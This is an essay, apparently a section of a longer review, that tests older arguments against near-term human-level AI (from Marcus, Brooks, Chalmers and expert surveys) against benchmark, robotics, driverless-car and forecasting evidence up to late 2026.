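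Marcus concluded that such systems do not learn what a paddle or a wall is, only what to do in the exact situations they have practised. Vicarious was promoting a rival method that coped with several of the changes, but Marcus noted that it apparently could not learn many different games, as DeepMind's system could. He found the same weakness in systems that process language. When researchers added a misleading sentence to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of 16 networks fell from 75% to 36%.

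ARC-AGI-3 is a much harder test of the same ability. Players get unfamiliar games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, and frontier models scored under 1%. In November ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but it scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

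The model was the same in both setups, so the 30-point gap comes from the software around it. This means the model probably didn't fail games in the standard setup because it lacked some basic ability that deep learning can't supply. But it did need engineers to arrange its working conditions, which a person playing an unfamiliar game does not. How much this matters depends on what the engineers provided. Letting the model keep its notes from one move to the next is like giving a player a pencil, but if the engineers gave it hints about how these games tend to work, they would have done some of the transfer themselves.

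Even 70.3% would have been hard to reconcile with the transfer argument as made in 2019, when an agent could fail at a game it had trained on because the paddle had been moved. But developers had time to train on similar games in the eight months between the two results, and any improvement from that training would reflect practice more than transfer.

Many researchers still think models generalize worse than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse". He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Sutskever expected the second to have the better career, and said that models are like the first, only more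 so. Aw and colleagues describe learning from little data and generalizing to tasks they weren't trained on as a major challenge for the best AI systems of 2026.

Sutskever's view is compatible with the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Networks may still be poor at going beyond their training examples, as Marcus's were in 1997. Training on more kinds of task leaves fewer tasks that are far from any example, so scores on new tests can rise quickly even if networks get no better at going beyond their examples. The weakness would then show up mostly in jobs that are unlike anything in training and leave little time for practice, such as plumbing in an unfamiliar old house.

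### Common sense

In their 2015 review, Marcus and Davis listed questions that anyone can answer without special training, such as whether Prince William was taller than his baby son Prince George, whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether pushing a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Marcus wrote in 2018 that, as far as he knew, nobody had even tried to answer such questions with deep learning.

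Current LLMs answer all three easily. That is weak evidence of common sense, because the questions have been in print for more than ten years and the answers are probably in the training data. Marcus's 2018 paper also asked how best to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and whether to major in maths or neuroscience. "No training set will tell us that," he wrote. He was thinking of a set of labelled examples for one task, but a training set that includes much of the public web contains plenty of advice on both.

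The Winograd Schema Challenge was supposed to be harder to pass by memorizing. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase. The sentences are otherwise identical, so grammar doesn't help. Later in 2019, after GPT-2 had scored 70.7% on the challenge, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected about 44,000 similar problems, called WinoGrande, and trained a network from Facebook on them. The network then scored 90.1% on the original challenge.

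The same network scored at most 79.1% on WinoGrande itself, where people scored 94%, because the researchers had filtered out problems that a network could solve from word associations alone. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Marcus, Davis and their co-authors accepted that machines had beaten the Winograd test but not that they had acquired common sense. This position is reasonable, but it means that a test experts chose in advance did not measure what they wanted.

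In *The Flip Test* (November 2026), Luo, Yu and colleagues use the same method with pictures. They made 300 pairs of nearly identical images in which a small difference changes what happens next. In one pair, a box rests a few millimetres before or past the point where it would fall off a table. They gave each image to 11 AI models that generate video and checked whether the videos showed the right outcome. A model had to get both images in a pair right, so random guessing would score 25%.

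The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, scored 18.3%. It did better on realistic scenes (31.3%), but none of the models exceeded 5.3% on simulated ones. Models can score below chance on this test because one that always shows the box falling gets every pair wrong, and because unclear videos count as failures. Some of the pairs are so close that a person might get them wrong too. But the models changed their predictions about as often when the difference didn't matter as when it did, which difficulty judging distances alone would not explain.

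Models that answer in words did better than the video models on the same images, but Gemini 3.6 Flash still missed many of the changes that mattered. It changed its prediction in 61% of cases where the outcome changed, and in 15% of cases where an equally large difference had no effect.

Luo and colleagues also tried an AI agent that wrote code to measure the image, and its predictions changed close to the right point. Adding a physics simulator altered only 4 of its 761 predictions. So once the agent had measured how far the box stuck out, it already had enough knowledge of physics to predict whether the box would fall. The video models had a separate problem, because even the best one got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong when the researchers told it the correct outcome.

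## Arguments from the history of AI and of other fields

The last three arguments on the AI Impacts page rest on track records. Researchers have failed for decades at some tasks, they have wrongly expected human-level AI before, and other hard sciences took centuries.

### Lack of progress

In *Hard Things Today* (2018), Brooks listed seven things that AI could hardly do: perceive the world as people do, handle objects, read a book, diagnose and repair things, relate behaviour to maps, write or debug a program, and bond with people. AI Impacts cites only the section on handling objects for this argument, but the other six help show where AI has and hasn't progressed.

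Brooks was most emphatic about programming, and said AI that could understand, debug and improve code was "not even in the same galaxy" as the systems of 2018. To show how hard this was, he wrote a short routine that reverses a list, replaced every meaningful name with a single letter, and sent it to two colleagues. One worked out what it did, and the other got part of the way. Brooks was confident that no program could do the same, because if one existed, every programmer would be using it.

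Programmers now use such tools every day. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, acknowledged "real progress" in coding assistants, though he called the field narrow. The research group METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

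Reading has improved almost as much. Brooks argued that a book leaves out whatever its writer expects readers to know, and that even mathematical proofs skip steps. Claude's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to supply every step. LLMs also easily answer the common-sense questions that Brooks borrowed from Marcus and Davis. In 2026, he complained that ChatGPT had once given him detailed instructions for using functions that did not exist, and he thought that LLMs still needed some mechanism for long-term memory of events.

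Robot hands have changed much less. In 1977 Brooks programmed a robot arm at Stanford that had two parallel fingers, and forty years later his company was selling a hand with the same basic design. In January 2026 he reported very slow progress on hands with fingers, although suction grippers had become much better at picking goods out of jumbled piles. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

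Brooks runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he is not a neutral judge of rivals that make humanoids. But several of those rivals agree with him. In December 2025 the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics told the *Wall Street Journal* that his company was still trying to figure out how to make a humanoid that does useful work.

It is unclear how much of this shortfall is due to AI and how much to hardware. Brooks pointed out in 2018 that a person holding a cheap plastic grabber is more dexterous than any robot hand, even though the grabber has no sense of touch. He also says that human operators control the robots when humanoid companies demonstrate manipulation in person. Both observations suggest that existing hardware could do more with a better controller, so the shortfall would be at least partly a failure of AI.

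Developers hope to close the gap with more training data. Brooks thinks they are collecting the wrong kind, because they train robots mainly on what a task looks like and neglect the forces involved. Software is much easier, because a model can quickly test thousands of versions of a program, whereas a robot has to practise in real time and may break things.

Diagnosis and repair show the same split. An LLM can suggest why a toilet won't flush if somebody describes the problem, but a repair robot would first have to reach the toilet. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks reported in mid-2026 that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around just about any American home, with its steps and clutter. He considered maps the item closest to a solution. In January he wrote that Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum now navigate impressively indoors, but that neither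 can handle steps.

Bonding between people and robots was the most speculative item. Around 2000, Brooks's student Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head with which people held something like conversations, although it spoke only nonsense syllables. Brooks asked whether people and robots could come to feel real empathy for each other. LLMs hold much better conversations than Kismet did, but Brooks wrote in January 2026 that developers still had more work to do before an agent could talk as if it understood people's emotions and expectations. He does not expect a robot that seems as attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

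#### Driverless cars

Brooks's example for perception was a car vision system that mistook a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign because the stop sign had a few strips of tape on it. Driverless taxis now provide much better evidence of what machines can perceive on a road. Waymo, Google's sister company, had about 1,800 cars in five American cities by August 2025, according to an estimate cited by Brooks. It planned to reach ten cities in 2026.

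Brooks says this is not what companies promised, because the cars still rely on three groups of people. Customer agents take calls from passengers, remote staff send instructions when a car can't handle a situation, and gig workers do jobs such as shutting doors that passengers leave open. The cars' dependence on remote staff became obvious during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and waiting cars blocked busy junctions.

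The staff's help matters for the AI Impacts list because its definition of human-level AI requires machines to work unaided. How much it matters depends on how often the staff step in, which Waymo does not publish. Brooks says people believe they step in every few miles. If one person can advise many cars, machines have taken over most of a taxi driver's work, even though they still fall short of the definition.

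Waymo also has trouble with unusual situations. Brooks reports that it pulled back from driving on freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents, and that its cars caused traffic jams lasting several hours in San Francisco on 4 July, when crowds came to watch the fireworks.

#### Exams

In 2018, Brooks was "supremely confident" that AI would need more than fifty years to meet the requirements for an MIT degree. His evidence was that a program by James Slagle had outperformed MIT students on a first-year calculus exam in 1961, yet fifty-seven years later no machine was close to earning a degree. Brooks argued that an exam works for people because anyone who passes it has general competence in the subject, but that a machine can pass without that competence.

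The forecast is hard to test strictly, since an MIT degree includes laboratory work and, as Brooks joked, a swimming test. But his objection has aged badly in mathematics. Todd expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, as in Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, and having new insights. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, and in the same year AI solved hundreds of open problems. High test scores in mathematics turned out to be a good sign of real ability, unlike those on the Winograd challenge, which machines beat without convincing Marcus and Davis that they had common sense.

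AI Impacts also cites Michael Jordan's 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. Jordan complained that people were calling advances in statistics and data engineering "AI" while the original goal of imitating human intelligence remained far off. The AI Impacts page gives open-ended question-answering, along with robot arms, as an example of an old unsolved task. Open-ended question-answering is now one of the most familiar uses of LLMs.

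### Past predictions

Chalmers observed that the pioneers of each new AI method tend to make optimistic predictions, and that disappointment follows. This happened with hand-written programs, machine learning and artificial evolution. Many of the predictions were not obviously unreasonable at the time, so he thought their failure should make people reassess how likely such predictions are to come true. On this argument, researchers' optimism about deep learning is weak evidence that it will succeed, because researchers were optimistic about earlier methods too.

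Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity* that the statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than any person would exist by 2000, and that Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that runaway AI progress would come by 2021. Chalmers himself said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, or before about 2040, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

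Optimistic predictions about driverless cars have continued to fail. Brooks tracks 20 that executives and others had made by 2017. Eighteen were supposed to come true by the end of 2025, and by his count none has.

But pessimistic forecasts made since 2019 have also been badly wrong. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, 28 years before that date. Todd reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

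Not all forecasters underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one exercise was mostly right about tests related to AI research. But these forecasters were unusually bullish. Their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

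The failures of pessimistic forecasts partly weaken Chalmers's argument. If forecasters had always been too optimistic, it would make sense to push every new date later. They have erred in both directions, so the record is better evidence that AI is hard to predict than that it always disappoints. However, most of the recent pessimistic failures concern mathematics, software and money, while the old optimistic ones concerned human-level AI as a whole. No forecast of human-level AI has yet proved too pessimistic, because it hasn't arrived.

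Chalmers's warning still applies to new predictions. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the same year. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report does not define AGI, which will make the prediction hard to score.

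#### Surveys of experts

One way to forecast human-level AI is to ask experts how much of the distance the field has covered and assume that progress continues at the same rate. Bergal compared two surveys that did this. The economist Robin Hanson asked people who had worked in their subfields for at least 20 years, and they put their progress over the last 20 years at 5 to 10% of the distance. At 5% per 20 years, the whole distance takes 400 years, with 380 still to go. At 10%, it takes 200 years, with 180 to go.

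AI Impacts asked a similar question but included people with as little as two years in the field, and their answers implied about 36 more years. Respondents with at least 20 years' experience implied about 140. Bergal explained that progress had been slow for much of the previous 20 years and had then accelerated, so veterans were averaging over slow years while newcomers had seen mostly fast ones. If 10% of the distance took five years instead of 20, the same method would give 50 years in all instead of 200. The method therefore depends heavily on which years people count, and it goes wrong whenever progress changes speed.

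AI Impacts has also asked researchers for dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) combines the answers to each survey into a single forecast. The table gives the year in which each forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Machines able to take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
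| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two columns describe nearly the same event, since an occupation consists of tasks, yet the dates are about 70 years apart in 2023. Answers to the "every task" question also depended on how it was framed. People who gave a probability for a fixed year reached 50% after 34 years, while those who gave a year for a fixed probability reached it after 17. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the results depend on judgement calls about how to fit and combine the answers. The exact dates therefore mean little, but the changes in them are more informative. The "every task" date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the year after ChatGPT came out.

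A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) came closer to the question behind the AI Impacts list. According to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), 76% of 475 researchers in the AAAI's March 2025 report thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. This is good evidence of what researchers believed, but the question was about scaling, which is narrower than current methods. Someone could doubt that bigger models will be enough and still expect a new combination of known techniques to succeed.

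Lee describes a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which polled a panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. Their median date for AGI was 2050. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. This standard is in some ways easier than AI Impacts', because it excludes physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person.

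All of these dates deserve scepticism, and confident pessimism deserves as much of it as confident optimism. *How We’re Predicting AI* examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, made from the 1950s onwards. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

### Other fields

In *How We Got Here* (2018), Brooks suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years, and compared it with other slow problems. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, Rainer Weiss outlined a successful way to detect them in 1967, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Controlled nuclear fusion had been "forty years away for well over sixty years". Chemistry took millennia to develop, despite the reward for turning lead into gold.

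His last example was P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Solving it requires no new equipment, "just thinking", but it had been open for 47 years at the time and was still open in December 2026.

These examples show that a problem can stay open for a century even when brilliant people work on it. They cannot show how likely this is for AI, because Brooks picked them for being slow. A different selection would suggest that progress is fast. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and built the first reactor four years later. The growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised Brooks himself. It launched 46 times in its first eight years, and eight years later its total had reached 582.

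The comparison also leaves out how far along AI is. In 2014, gravitational waves had gone undetected for 98 years, but physicists were one year from success. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed that if we know only how long something has lasted so far, the chance that it will last at least *k* times as long again is 1/(1 + *k*). The organized search for human-level AI began 70 years ago, in 1956, so the rule gives a 50% chance that it will last at least another 70 years and a 26% chance (70/270) that it will last at least another 200.

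So on age alone, Brooks's "hundreds of years" is possible but not the best guess. But age alone is not a good guide, and evidence about recent progress should count for much more. In 2014, Gott's rule would have given even odds of waiting at least another 98 years to detect gravitational waves, which were detected in 2015.

How long a problem takes to solve also depends on who is working on it. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for more than a century longer than P versus NP, and would have fitted well on Brooks's list in 2018. It was resolved in 2026, with an AI doing much of the work. If AI also speeds up AI research, the pace of earlier sciences, in which people did all the thinking, becomes a less useful guide to how fast AI will progress.

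### How far machines still fall short

Even so, AI at the end of 2026 is far from doing every task better and more cheaply than people, most clearly in physical care. Brooks predicted in 2018 that before 2028 no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting them out of bed, washing them and helping them use the toilet. In mid-2026 he knew of no robot that could do even one of these reliably, and of no plausible demonstration of a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house.

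Machines also fall short in office work. Todd reports that AI was assisting with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and that it had not greatly affected employment by October 2026. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because employers take time to adopt new tools. METR's measure is more direct. Todd had forecast that by the end of 2026 models would complete six-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and in October he thought they were on track to do so. But many jobs involve projects that last for weeks, and a worker who failed at one task in five would need a lot of supervision.
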